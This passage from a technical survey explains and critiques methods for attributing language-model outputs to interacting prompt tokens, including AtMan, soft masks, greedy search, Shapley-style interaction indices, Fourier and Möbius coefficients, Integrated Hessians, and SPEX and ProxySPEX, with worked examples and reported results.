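AtMan, from Deiseroth and colleagues, handles redundant causes by masking tokens with similar embeddings together, on the assumption that they carry the same information. This avoids a search for the group to mask.

In its basic form, AtMan is a softer version of leave-one-out. It multiplies the attention logits of one token by 1 − f (with f = 0.9) in every head and layer, and measures how much less probable the target becomes. For the prompt "Ben likes to eat burgers and", with "fries" as the target, "burgers" gets the highest score. The method runs the model once per token and needs no backward pass, which saves a lot of memory.

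Multiplying a logit is less predictable than adding a bias to it. Multiplying a logit of 3 by 0.1 cuts the token's contribution before normalisation to about 7% of its original size. If the logit is −3, the same multiplication makes the contribution about 15 times larger, so AtMan can increase attention to a token it is supposed to suppress. An additive bias like ABO's changes every contribution by the same factor.

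To deal with redundancy, AtMan suppresses each token together with the tokens whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to its own. If a prompt contains the password "Yin" twice, each copy gets a high score because AtMan suppresses both at once. Leave-one-out would give both a score near zero. AtMan needs no additional runs of the model to do this, since it still suppresses one group per token.

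The shortcut depends on similar tokens being interchangeable. In the induction example, "Tamsin Orlov … Tamsin", the two occurrences of "Tamsin" have the same embedding but different roles, and the output depends on both. AtMan would suppress them together, so their separate contributions couldn't be measured. It would also miss redundancy between words with dissimilar embeddings. Deiseroth and colleagues developed the shortcut mainly for images. They note that cosine similarity works well there partly because of how the image encoder was trained, so the results may not carry over to text.

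AtMan's output is also still one score per token, so it hides the groups unless the map marks which tokens AtMan suppressed together.

### Learned soft masks

A search can also avoid trying sets one by one if it lets each token be partly present. An optimiser can then follow the gradient to adjust all the tokens at once, and round each token's value to 0 or 1 at the end. Chang and colleagues tried this for necessary sets on Alpaca with LLaMA-2. After rounding, the probability ratio was 0.825, hardly better than the 0.842 for random tokens and much worse than JoPA's 0.549. They blame the rounding, since the best mixture of partly present tokens may not be close to any good set.

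Soft masks have worked better on images. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, present SEAMS, a method that looks for a small sufficient set of pixels. It keeps the selected pixels and replaces the others with a mixture of a blurred copy and a heavily distorted copy of the same image. The optimiser then minimises

(difference between the model's outputs on the mixed and original images)² + λα

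where α is a learned budget for how much of the image the mask may keep. Because pixels compete for this budget, most mask values end up close to 0 or 1 without a separate rounding step.

When Trędowicz and colleagues kept only the top-ranked 10% of pixels and filled in the rest, the average probability of the target class on one vision transformer was 74.2%, compared with 56.4% for the best competing method. Masks that preserve a class probability mostly agreed between runs on the same model, with an overlap of about 0.6 (the area both masks select divided by the area either selects). Between two different architectures, the overlap was only 0.13.

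SEAMS shows that the selected pixels are sufficient together with the blurred and distorted background, which still contains some information about the image. Text has no obvious equivalent of blurring, so a similar method for prompts would need a different way to replace the tokens it doesn't select. The search is also slow, at about 49 seconds per image in the main comparison, although a 5-second run did as well or better when the test kept only 10% of the pixels.

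### Why greedy search can miss complementary tokens

Greedy search builds a set by repeatedly adding the token that helps most, given the tokens it has already chosen. If it starts from a blank prompt, it can overlook a complementary pair. Adding either token alone leaves the target at 0, so the search chooses an unrelated token that raises the target by 0.01 before either of them. The contribution of one member of the pair rises from 0 to 1 only after the other is in the set.

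Searching in the opposite direction moves the problem to redundant pairs. If a greedy search starts with the full prompt and removes tokens to find a necessary set, removing either copy of a password changes nothing, so the result gives no reason to remove either copy first. Soft masks have less of this problem because they can start with every token half present, which makes the slope for each token ½ in both kinds of pair, as in the earlier table of slopes.

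The usual defence of greedy search is submodularity. A function of sets is submodular if adding a token to a set never increases the value by more than adding it to a smaller set contained in the first. If the function also starts at zero and never decreases, greedy search always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best value for a set of the same size. Redundant causes fit the submodularity condition because a second copy adds less than the first, but complementary causes violate it.

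Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, show that the guarantee also fails for a score that many greedy methods for images use. This score combines sufficiency and necessity:

F(S) = v(S) + v(all) − v(all except S)

The first term measures how well S works alone, and the other two measure how much the output drops without it. For any set S, the scores of S and of the remaining regions add up to the same constant, 2v(all). Suppose that F is submodular, which means that for any two sets A and B

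F(A) + F(B) ≥ F(A or B) + F(A and B)

where "A or B" contains everything in either set and "A and B" contains what they share. The same inequality must hold for the complements of A and B. Replacing the score of each complement with the constant minus the score of the original set reverses the inequality, so both directions hold and the two sides are equal. F must then be additive, with a fixed contribution from each region. Greedy search would only have to sort the regions in that case, so the guarantee applies only where nobody needs it.

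The combined score F can still help with a simple complementary pair. For every pair in the first section's table, F is 0 for the empty set, 1 for either token alone and 2 for both. Each complementary token does nothing alone but is necessary in the full prompt, so adding it raises F and greedy search selects both. But F is identical for additive, complementary, redundant and reversing pairs, so it can't be used to tell how the tokens interact.

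The improvement disappears when complementary causes have backups. Suppose a password is split between two sentences and the document repeats both. Adding any one of the four sentences to a blank prompt has no effect, and neither does removing any one from the full prompt. All four start with a gain of 0, so greedy search ranks any slightly useful sentence above them.

Gu and colleagues show how interactions can vary by greedily adding regions of one image for two vision models. If the score were submodular and never decreased, each region would add no more than the one before it. Grounding DINO's gains roughly follow this pattern, but Florence-2's tend to grow, which suggests that its regions work largely in combination. One image can't show how common either pattern is.

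Their own method, PhaseWin, speeds up greedy search by not rescoring every remaining region at each step. On images that CLIP ViT-L/14 classified correctly, it cut the number of model runs from 1,736 to 872. Its insertion score, which measures how quickly the output recovers as the chosen regions return, fell only from 0.824 to 0.799. PhaseWin doesn't solve the problem with complementary causes, because it discards regions whose gain is very small compared with the best one, and a region may have no gain until its partner is present. Its theoretical guarantee also assumes that the main part of the score has diminishing gains, which strong complementary effects would violate.

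### Choosing k and interpreting the result

Users of JoPA have to choose k without knowing how many tokens jointly cause the output. With k = 1, the method only finds the token with the highest leave-one-out score and can't detect redundancy. If k is too large, the set includes irrelevant tokens. Chang and colleagues found that the probability of the original response fell sharply up to k = 2 and more slowly up to k = 5, but the right k for a particular prompt may differ.

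A check after the search can remove irrelevant tokens from the set. It restores each token in turn while the others stay masked. If the output remains absent, that token was not needed, and the next check can continue without it. When no more tokens can be dropped, the set is minimal, provided that restoring text doesn't destroy the output. This takes only a few extra runs for small sets, and it would expose the irrelevant word that JoPA might pair with a complementary cause.

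Even a minimal set may be one of several equally good ones, and a reader may wrongly conclude that the model ignored the tokens left out. De Cao and colleagues describe this mistake as hindsight bias. Chang and colleagues ran JoPA with three random seeds and found that its average results barely changed, but they don't report whether it selected the same tokens each time, and different sets could have had the same effect. Searching again with the first set's tokens excluded would reveal some alternatives, but not those that share a token with that set.

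A set of tokens doesn't show how its members combine to cause the output. If masking two tokens together destroys the output, they might be redundant, their effects might add up, or one might contribute nothing. For the three tokens that JoPA usually returns, running the model on all eight combinations of present and masked tokens, with the rest of the prompt unchanged, would distinguish these cases. That takes far fewer runs than the 50 swaps used to find the tokens.

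## Scores for interactions between tokens

Running a model with every combination of three tokens present or absent gives eight values, few enough to read directly. Ten tokens give 1,024 values, which are too many to read without a summary. Interaction scores summarize them by assigning numbers to pairs and larger sets of tokens as well as to single tokens. There are several definitions of these scores, and the same pair can have a positive interaction under one and a negative interaction under another.

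### Möbius coefficients

The Möbius coefficient of a set S, which game theorists call its Harsanyi dividend, is the part of v(S) that the smaller sets inside S don't account for:

a(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T)

The sum covers every subset T of S, including S itself and the empty set. A single token's score is v(1) − v(no token), and a pair's score is its interaction as defined in the first section.

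| Pair | Coefficient of each token | Coefficient of the pair | Shapley value of each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | ½ | 0 | ½ + 0 = ½ |
| Complementary | 0 | +1 | 0 + ½ = ½ |
| Redundant | 1 | −1 | 1 − ½ = ½ |
| Reversing | −1 | +3 | −1 + 3/2 = ½ |

The Shapley value does not distinguish between four different patterns, as the last column shows. It divides each set's coefficient equally among the set's members and adds up each member's shares, which gives ½ in all four cases.

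Adding up the Möbius coefficients of all the sets that a mask leaves intact gives v exactly, as with the group scores of You and colleagues. But there are as many coefficients as masks, so a list of them is shorter than a list of v for every mask only if most coefficients are close to zero. Ten tokens that the model needs together require a single coefficient of 1, whereas with ten redundant tokens, all 1,023 non-empty sets have a coefficient of +1 or −1.

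A Möbius coefficient also describes what its tokens do when everything else is masked, which can be misleading in a real prompt. For example, a prompt may contain a question and two copies of the password that answers it. Without the question, the copies have no effect, so the coefficient of the two copies is 0. Their redundancy appears only in the coefficient of all three parts, which is −1. The interaction of the two copies is −1 when the question is unmasked, as in the tables of the first section.

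### Fourier coefficients

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, define the Fourier coefficient of a set T as

F(T) = (1/2^n) Σ (−1)^|S∩T| v(S)

Here S runs over all the masks, and |S∩T| is the number of tokens in T that the mask keeps. The formula adds the target's value for each mask where that number is even, subtracts the value where the number is odd, and divides the total by the number of masks.

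| Pair | F of the empty set | F of each token | F of the pair | Share of variance due to the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | ½ | −¼ | 0 | 0 |
| Complementary | ¼ | −¼ | +¼ | 1/3 |
| Redundant | ¾ | −¼ | −¼ | 1/3 |
| Reversing | −¼ | −¼ | +¾ | 9/11 |

The coefficient of the empty set is the average of v. Each token's coefficient is minus half its weight in a linear surrogate, so it is the same in every row. A token that raises the target therefore gets a negative coefficient. If S stood for the masked tokens instead, as in some papers, the coefficients of odd-sized sets would change sign. The pair's coefficient is a quarter of the interaction, and it differs from row to row.

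Fourier coefficients are practical because their basis is orthonormal. Each set has its own pattern of +1 and −1 over the masks, and the product of two different patterns averages to zero. The squares of all the coefficients, except that of the empty set, therefore add up to the variance of v. Leaving a coefficient out of a surrogate adds exactly its square to the mean squared error, whatever other terms the surrogate contains. The last column of the table follows from this, as do the R² values of the linear surrogates in the section on single scores, 2/3 and 2/11.

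Möbius coefficients have no such property, and they can amplify errors. The two kinds are related by

a(T) = (−2)^|T| Σ F(U)

where the sum covers T and every larger set U that contains it. An error of 0.001 in the Fourier coefficient of a ten-token set becomes an error of about 1 in its Möbius coefficient. Kang and colleagues report that an earlier algorithm, which searched for a small number of large Möbius coefficients, fails in practice for this reason.

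The advantage holds on average over random masks, few of which leave the prompt close to the original. When the target is 1 only if ten tokens are all present, every Fourier coefficient is 1/1,024 in size. A surrogate that drops all of them except the average has a mean squared error below 0.001, but it predicts a value near 0 for the full prompt, where the target is 1.

### Where the effects of larger sets go

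Explanations rarely list sets of more than two or three tokens. Let d be the size of the largest sets that receive a score. An interaction index is a rule for computing the scores of sets of up to d tokens, and it must also determine how the effects of larger sets count toward those scores.

For a pair, the common indices all average the same quantity:

Δ(T) = v(T with both) − v(T with 1) − v(T with 2) + v(T)

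This is the interaction of tokens 1 and 2 when T is the set of other tokens that the mask keeps. The Möbius coefficient is this interaction when T is empty. Four times the Fourier coefficient is its unweighted average over all T. The indices below weight each T according to its size.

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, compare the indices by four axioms, each of which extends a property of the Shapley value:

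- Linearity: if one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Symmetry: interchangeable tokens get equal scores, alone and in sets.
- Dummy: a token that never changes the target adds nothing, so its own score and the score of every set containing it are zero.
- Efficiency: all the scores together add up to the difference between the full prompt and the blank one.

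Only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms when d = 1, but many indices satisfy them when d is 2 or more, so each proposal has to add a condition or drop one of the axioms.

The Shapley interaction index replaces efficiency with a recursive rule. Under this rule, the score of a pair is token 1's Shapley value when token 2 is always present, minus its Shapley value when token 2 is always absent. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) keeps efficiency and adds an axiom that effects needing more than d tokens may contribute only to the scores of sets of size d. The score of a smaller set is its Möbius coefficient.

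Faith-Shap also satisfies all four axioms, but it chooses the scores that best predict v. The prediction for a mask is the sum of the scores of all the sets it leaves intact, and the index minimises a weighted squared error over all masks. The weights are largest for nearly blank and nearly complete prompts, and the predictions for the blank and the full prompt must be exact. Weighting every mask equally gives Faith-Banzhaf, which does not satisfy the efficiency axiom. Faith-Banzhaf makes the same predictions as a surrogate that keeps only the Fourier coefficients up to size d.

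### Three tokens that the model needs together

Suppose v is 1 when the prompt keeps all three tokens and 0 otherwise. The only non-zero Möbius coefficient belongs to the triple, so an index with d = 2 must represent a three-token effect using only scores for single tokens and pairs. The last three columns give the sum of the scores of the tokens and pairs that remain.

| Index | Each token | Each pair | One token kept | Two kept | All three kept |
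|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value of v | – | – | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley interaction | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 7/6 | 5/2 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | −1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Faith-Banzhaf (with a constant of 1/8) | −1/4 | 1/2 | −1/8 | 1/8 | 7/8 |

The Shapley interaction index adds up to 5/2 because the token scores add up to 1, the full effect, and the pair scores add another 3/2. The excess grows for larger groups, because the pair scores add up to t/2 when the effect requires t tokens together.

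Each Shapley-Taylor score is easy to interpret on its own. For example, each token scores 0 because it has no effect alone. But the scores for two tokens and their pair add up to a third of the effect, when two tokens actually have no effect. Faith-Shap halves the total squared error, from 1/3 to 1/6, but gives each token a score of −1/6. A reader could easily conclude that each token lowers the target, which none of them ever does. The negative scores only correct for pair scores that are too large. With d = 3, both indices return the Möbius coefficients, so they agree.

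Disagreements about the sign of a pair's score are harder to dismiss. In an example from Tsai and colleagues, eleven people can work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person adds 1 to the payoff, and each pair subtracts 0.1 because they cooperate poorly. A pair's score is +0.1 under Shapley-Taylor, 0 under the Shapley interaction index and −0.091 under Faith-Shap. All three methods average the same interactions but weight them differently. The interaction between two people is +1.9 if nobody else is working, −1.1 if one other person is, and −0.1 if more are. The case where nobody else is working gets 18% of the weight in Shapley-Taylor, 10% in the Shapley interaction index and 4.5% in Faith-Shap, which is enough to change the sign.

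Tsai and colleagues consider a value near −0.1 the intuitive answer. It is intuitive if the question is what happens when two people leave the full team, but +1.9 would be more relevant to a question about building a team from nothing. The same applies to prompts, where deleting a few words and writing a minimal prompt are different tasks.

Tokens that interact can also receive an interaction score of zero. If any two of three sentences are enough for the answer, a pair's interaction is +1 without the third sentence and −1 with it. The Shapley interaction index averages these to 0, which Dhamdhere and colleagues regard as a defect. Faith-Shap also gives each pair 0, and it gives each single sentence 1/3. Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 1/3 and each single sentence 0, so its scores show that there is an interaction but not that its sign changes.

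The indices mostly agree on simpler patterns. In the example with the question and two copies of the password, the copies' pair score is −1/3 under Shapley-Taylor and −1/2 under the other two indices. These negative scores reflect the copies' redundancy, which the pair's Möbius coefficient does not show.

Tsai and colleagues also applied Faith-Shap to a BERT model that rated the first two sentences of film reviews, using 4,000 masks per review. In "I have Never forgot this movie", the words "Never" and "forgot" each had a negative score, but the pair scored +0.818. In "Only good", both words had positive scores, but the pair scored −0.375. In a separate test on 15-word texts, they estimated the pair scores to a fixed accuracy with about 890 runs for Faith-Shap, 2,780 for Shapley-Taylor and 3,960 for the Shapley interaction index. They used regression for Faith-Shap and sampled random orders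 for the other two, so the comparison is partly between estimation methods.

### Second derivatives

Gradients can replace masks here too. The second derivative of the target with respect to two inputs measures how much a small change in one alters the effect of the other. The Hessian is the matrix of these derivatives for every pair of inputs.

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, derive pair scores by applying integrated gradients twice. The integrated-gradients score of feature i is itself a function of the input, so the method can attribute that score to every feature j. For two different features and a baseline b, the result is

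Γ(i, j) = (x_i − b_i)(x_j − b_j) ∫∫ αβ ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j (b + αβ(x − b)) dα dβ

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. On the multilinear extension of a token pair, the second derivative is constant and equal to the interaction. The double integral of αβ is ¼, so Γ(1, 2) is +¼ for the complementary pair, −¼ for the redundant pair and +¾ for the reversing pair. These are the same numbers as the Fourier coefficients.

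The scores Γ(i, j), including the terms Γ(i, i), add up to the difference between the output and the baseline. Janizek and colleagues interpret Γ(i, i) as the main effect of feature i after its interactions are subtracted. That interpretation is doubtful for complementary causes. Γ(1, 1) and Γ(2, 2) are both ¼ for the complementary pair, so it would count half of a purely joint effect as two separate main effects.

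The method, called Integrated Hessians, can detect interactions that single-feature scores miss. Suppose that either of two features alone raises the output to 1, but both together return it to 0 (the exclusive-or function). When both are present, integrated gradients gives each a score of 0, the same as when both are absent. Integrated Hessians gives their interaction a score of −½. For long texts, Dhamdhere and colleagues used integrated gradients to select a few influential words, then computed Shapley-Taylor scores only among those. This common shortcut would leave out two words whose effects cancel in this way.

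The popular activation function ReLU is zero for negative inputs and a straight line for positive ones. A network built only from such linear pieces has second derivatives of zero almost everywhere, however strongly its inputs interact. To avoid this problem, Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU with SoftPlus, a smooth curve of nearly the same shape, without retraining the network. They also explain that the Hessian at the input alone isn't enough, because in their exclusive-or network the output is flat around every data point and the interaction is visible only along the path from the baseline.

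Two sentiment models classified the sentence "this movie was not bad" differently. A transformer classified it as positive with 98.2% confidence and had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A smaller convolutional network classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence, and its interactions were mostly negative, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". Given these interaction scores, a plausible reason for the error is that the smaller network had not learned the negation.

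A method can use the Hessian without scoring interactions. Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues, in *Can Linear Attributions Explain Nonlinear LLMs?*, introduce HEAT, which later became *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*. Both papers promise to capture second-order interactions. Their curvature term for token i is the average of

‖Π_i H Π_i r‖₁

over random vectors r, where H is the Hessian of the target's log-probability and Π_i keeps only the numbers that belong to token i's embedding. Because Π_i appears on both sides, the term measures how the effect of token i's embedding changes as that same embedding changes. The parts of the Hessian that link token i to other tokens drop out. On the multilinear extension the term is zero for all four pairs, since v is linear in each token.

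HETA adds this term to a measure of how much the output distribution changes when token i is masked, then multiplies the sum by the token's attention-based influence. It returns one non-negative score per token and is a first-order method. Scoring pairs would take little extra work, because the product H Π_i r already contains a block for every other token, which HETA discards. But the lengths of these blocks have no sign, so they couldn't distinguish complementary causes from redundant ones.

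HETA's main test measures whether credit falls on the passage that contains the answer rather than on an unrelated one, so it provides no evidence about interactions either. The reported results of 4.25 to 5.10 are also hard to interpret, because the measure subtracts one share of the total credit from another and can't exceed 1 when scores are non-negative.

### AND and OR interactions

Möbius coefficients are AND interactions, which contribute only when every token in their set is present. This is why it takes so many of them to describe redundant causes. Quanshi Zhang's research group also allows OR interactions, which contribute when at least one token in their set is present, so a single OR interaction of 1 describes ten redundant tokens.

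*Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions* gives the reconstruction requirement: *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023) splits the model's output into an AND part and an OR part whose interactions together must reproduce v on every mask. Many splits satisfy this. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) writes them as

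v_and(T) = ½v(T) + γ(T) and v_or(T) = ½v(T) − γ(T)

and chooses the numbers γ(T) that make the absolute values of all the interactions add up to the smallest total.

The best split for the complementary pair is one AND interaction of +1. For the redundant pair, it is one OR interaction of +1, whereas the Möbius description has three coefficients. The reversing pair becomes an OR interaction of −1 and an AND interaction of +2. In "never fails", either word makes the sentence negative, and the two together add enough to make it positive. This is closer to how a person would explain the phrase than the Möbius coefficients of −1, −1 and +3.

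For the additive pair, two separate effects of ½ have a total of 1, but so do an OR interaction of ½ and an AND interaction of ½, and both descriptions reproduce v exactly. The smallest-total criterion therefore can't determine whether the two tokens act independently or through two interactions that happen to balance. Favoring smaller sets would select the separate effects, but that would be another arbitrary choice.

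### Too many sets, and too long a list

The number of possible sets of d tokens grows roughly as n^d, where n is the length of the input. A prompt of 1,000 tokens has 166 million triples, so an index that needs a score for each becomes impractical. Butler and colleagues report a limit of about 20 inputs for a general framework that computes several indices. The usual response is that most interactions are negligible, so a method like SPEX or ProxySPEX can search for the large ones without listing the rest. *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning Over-Fitted Features* (2024), also from Quanshi Zhang's group, supports this with a bound on the number of AND and OR interactions above a fixed threshold. The bound grows as n^κ, with measured values of κ between 0.9 and 1.2, so it is roughly proportional to the length of the input.

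Butler and colleagues found that a surrogate needed only about 200 Fourier coefficients to stay as faithful as the full version on film reviews and captioned images. That is a tiny fraction of the possible sets, but 200 overlapping sets are still too many to take in at a glance. Fourier coefficients are also awkward to explain, because they depend on whether a mask keeps an odd or even number of tokens. Butler and colleagues give formulas that convert them into Shapley values, Faith-Shap and other indices, so software could compute with Fourier coefficients but show a few pair scores for the tokens a reader selects.

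The dependence on masking is more serious because it affects what the scores mean. The value of the blank prompt enters every Möbius coefficient with a weight of +1 or −1. If a different mask token changes only that value, by 0.2, then every coefficient changes by 0.2 in one direction or the other. A Fourier coefficient is a signed average over all 2^n masks, so the same change barely affects it.

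Whether the axioms hold depends on how the experimenter removes a feature. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) shows this for the Shapley-Taylor index. A feature that the model does not use gets no credit if removed features are replaced with random values chosen independently of the remaining ones. If the replacements have to fit the remaining features, an unused feature can get credit because it helps to predict one that the model uses. For example, if a second language model fills in the masked words of "Write a story about the doctor and his patient", it may well restore "doctor" from "patient". The two words will then look redundant even if the model under study needs both.

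Scores for single tokens also depend on the baseline, so this dependence isn't a reason to prefer them. Janizek and colleagues average over several baselines from the training data, so the result depends less on any one of them. But an average can hide that an interaction is positive under one kind of masking and negative under another. Computing the largest interactions separately with deletion, a neutral token and blocked attention would reveal such cases, and takes only a few extra runs for a handful of pairs.

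## Finding interactions in long prompts

Kang and colleagues designed SPEX to find the few large interactions in prompts of up to about 1,000 parts. In their question-answering tests, interactions accounted for roughly half or more of the variation in the language model's output.

### How SPEX identifies a set

SPEX assumes that most of the Fourier coefficients from the previous section are close to zero, and that the large ones belong to small sets, usually with fewer than five members. The members can be tokens, words or sentences, depending on how the experimenter divides the prompt.

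SPEX first draws eight random sets, each containing about half of the prompt's parts. Every combination of these sets defines a mask, which keeps a part if an odd number of the chosen sets contain it. This gives 2⁸ = 256 masks, however long the prompt is. SPEX runs the model on all 256 masked prompts and computes the Fourier transform of the outputs.

The result is only 256 numbers, so each one is a sum of many of the prompt's coefficients. Two coefficients are in the same sum if, for each of the eight random sets, their own sets both share an odd number of parts with it or both share an even number. If 100 coefficients are large, each has about a 68% chance of being the only large one in its sum. SPEX uses three independent draws, which raises the chance that a large coefficient is the only one in its sum at least once to about 97%.

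A sum with a single large coefficient shows roughly how large that coefficient is, but not which set it belongs to. To find the set, SPEX runs the 256 masks again with some parts flipped from kept to masked or from masked to kept. A coefficient changes sign if its set contains an odd number of the flipped parts. If the large coefficient in "Her acting never fails to impress" belongs to the set of "never" and "fails", flipping "never" and "to" changes its sign because only one of them is in the set, while flipping "never" and "fails" leaves it unchanged because both are.

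Flipping one part at a time would identify any set, but a prompt of 1,000 parts would need 1,000 rounds of 256 runs. SPEX needs 55 rounds because it chooses which parts to flip using a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code from digital communications. The pattern of sign changes then identifies any set of up to five parts. Small coefficients in the same sum act as noise and can make some signs wrong. In the basic version, decoding is certain to work if the size of the set plus the number of wrong signs is at most five, so a set of three parts can be decoded with up to two wrong signs.

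After SPEX identifies a coefficient, it subtracts that coefficient from every sum that includes it. This can leave another sum with only one large coefficient, and SPEX continues until it finds no more.

With the original unflipped round, a prompt of 1,000 parts takes 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 runs of the model. A prompt of 50 parts takes 27,648, so the number of runs grows slowly with prompt length. The masks are fixed in advance, so the runs can all happen in parallel. Methods that list every set don't necessarily need more runs, but they have to fit a weight for each set. SPEX's computation grows only roughly in proportion to the number of parts. For short prompts, Kang and colleagues suggest listing the small sets and fitting their Fourier coefficients directly.

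### How much of the output depends on interactions

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three datasets. Sentiment contains film reviews, which a DistilBERT model classified. DROP contains questions that require counting, adding or sorting facts in a passage, and HotpotQA contains questions that require information from several Wikipedia articles. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered both sets of questions. The researchers divided the Sentiment and DROP inputs into words and the HotpotQA inputs into sentences.

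The table shows the average R² on 10,000 new random masks per example. The linear surrogate is whichever of LIME and a regression on uniform masks scored higher. The last column gives the score of the best method that lists all sets up to a certain size, where Kang and colleagues could run such a method.

| Dataset | Parts | Coefficients SPEX found | Linear surrogate | SPEX | All sets listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
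| Sentiment | 8–15 | 370 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sentiment | 32–63 | 150 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Sentiment | 256–511 | 100 | 0.62 | 0.76 | – |
| Sentiment | 1,024–2,047 | 82 | 0.59 | 0.71 | – |
| DROP | 32–63 | 77 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| DROP | 256–511 | 57 | 0.44 | 0.48 | – |
| DROP | 512–1,023 | 36 | 0.48 | 0.55 | – |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 108 | 0.38 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| HotpotQA | 32–63 | 79 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
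| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 73 | 0.53 | 0.63 | – |

SPEX beats the linear surrogate in every row. The paper claims up to 20% better reconstruction for large inputs. This fits the longest reviews if the improvement is relative, since 0.71 is 12 points, or 20%, higher than 0.59. SPEX has no clear advantage in R² over methods that list all the sets, but it still works when there are too many sets to list.

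In these tests, each mask determines the target exactly, so any variance that the best possible linear surrogate fails to explain must come from interactions. The linear fits used tens of thousands of masks for at most about 2,000 weights, so they should be close to the best possible. By this measure, interactions account for 16% to 41% of the variance on Sentiment, 52% to 71% on DROP and 47% to 62% on HotpotQA. A list of single scores therefore misses much of the effect of removing text, especially in question answering.

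In long prompts, SPEX recovers only a small part of the variance that interactions account for. For DROP passages of 256 to 511 words, interactions account for about 56% of the variance, but SPEX improves on the linear surrogate by only 4 points. The rest may be spread over many small interactions, in which case the output isn't sparse, or it may include large ones that the decoding missed. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) provides independent evidence for sparsity. It extracted the interactions for 20 inputs in each combination of model and dataset, and nearly all were tiny compared with the strongest one. But thousands of tiny interactions can still add up to a large share of the variance.

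The Sentiment results for the shortest and longest reviews need some caution. A review of 14 words has 16,384 masks, fewer than the 21,504 runs in SPEX's budget, so an R² of 1.00 for the shortest reviews is no surprise. Standard DistilBERT models read at most 512 tokens. If the experimenters cut the longest reviews off there, most of the words in them had no effect on the output, which made the search easier. The longest DROP passages are better evidence that SPEX can handle about 1,000 parts.

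R² measures prediction accuracy on prompts with about half the text missing. Kang and colleagues also ran a removal test on the full prompt. For each method, they masked the group of parts whose removal its surrogate predicted would change the output most, then measured the actual change. With 32 to 63 parts, SPEX caused the largest changes on DROP and HotpotQA and did about as well as pair-based methods on Sentiment. With longer inputs, it did better than all the first-order methods. The interactions SPEX finds are therefore also useful for predicting the effects of small edits to the full prompt.

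### A wrong answer to the trolley problem

Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to investigate a mistake by GPT-4o mini. In their version of the trolley problem, the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. When asked whether it is true that one should not pull the lever, the model wrongly answered "False" about 92% of the time.

SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, report that replacing "trolley" with synonyms such as "tram" made little difference, but replacing all four words reduced the failure rate to nearly zero. The four words together may trigger the answer to the familiar version of the problem. Confirming the interaction would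 also require replacing only "pulling" and "lever", because if that alone corrected the answer, separate scores could have explained it.

Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct made the same mistake for different reasons. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the last sentence, which warns that pulling the lever may cause physical strain. As expected from the negative scores, deleting that sentence raised the model's accuracy from 11.8% to 20.8%, even though the warning should make the correct answer more likely.

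### ProxySPEX: fewer runs by assuming a hierarchy

Butler and colleagues estimate that SPEX needs about 20,000 runs to find interactions among up to five parts of a 100-part prompt, which is too many runs for a large model. Their method, ProxySPEX, assumes that when a set of parts has a large coefficient, most of its subsets do too.

To test this assumption, they took the sets with the k largest coefficients and removed each member in turn, leaving sets smaller by one. The direct subset rate is the average share of these smaller sets whose coefficients are also among the k largest. It was above 80% on 20 samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. They also found that they could build nearly all of the original sets from the empty set by adding one member at a time, with every set along the way also having one of the k largest coefficients.

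This evidence comes from DistilBERT and CLIP (which matches images to text) rather than from a generative language model. Butler and colleagues also ran SPEX until its R² exceeded 0.9 before measuring the hierarchy, so the result doesn't cover inputs like the long DROP passages, where SPEX fits poorly.

A Fourier hierarchy can also hold when the parts have no effect separately. For a complementary pair, neither token has any effect alone, but the pair, each token and the empty set all have coefficients of the same size. Each token gets a coefficient because half of the masks in the average contain the other token. The hierarchy can fail if effects cancel in the average. When any two of three sentences are enough for an answer, the single sentences and the triple have coefficients of size ¼, but every pair has a coefficient of 0. The five non-zero coefficients, including that of the empty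 set, still have a direct subset rate of 80%, so a high average can hide such exceptions.

ProxySPEX runs the model on randomly masked copies of the prompt, keeping each part with probability ½, then fits gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. These are small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. For the reversing pair, a tree might split first on "never" and then, on both branches, on "fails". With the idealised values from the first section, it predicts 0 when neither word is kept, −1 when only one is, and +1 when both are.

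The algorithm computes the Fourier coefficients from the tree without running the model again. At each split, it takes the value without the word and the value with it, then assigns their average to the current set and half their difference to the set with the word added. On the branch without "never", the leaves 0 and −1 give an average of −½ and a coefficient of +½ for "fails". On the branch with "never", the leaves −1 and +1 give 0 and −1. Applying the same rule to the split on "never" gives −¼ for the empty set and for each word, and +¾ for the pair, as in the previous section's table.

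Trees choose their splits greedily, so they can miss an interaction if none of its tokens changes the average output on its own. Random masks prevent this for complementary causes, because including each token raises the average output by ½. Greedy searches that start from a blank prompt don't have this advantage. The trees did poorly on an artificial function that Butler and colleagues built from ten random five-way interactions, without the smaller interactions those would normally contain.

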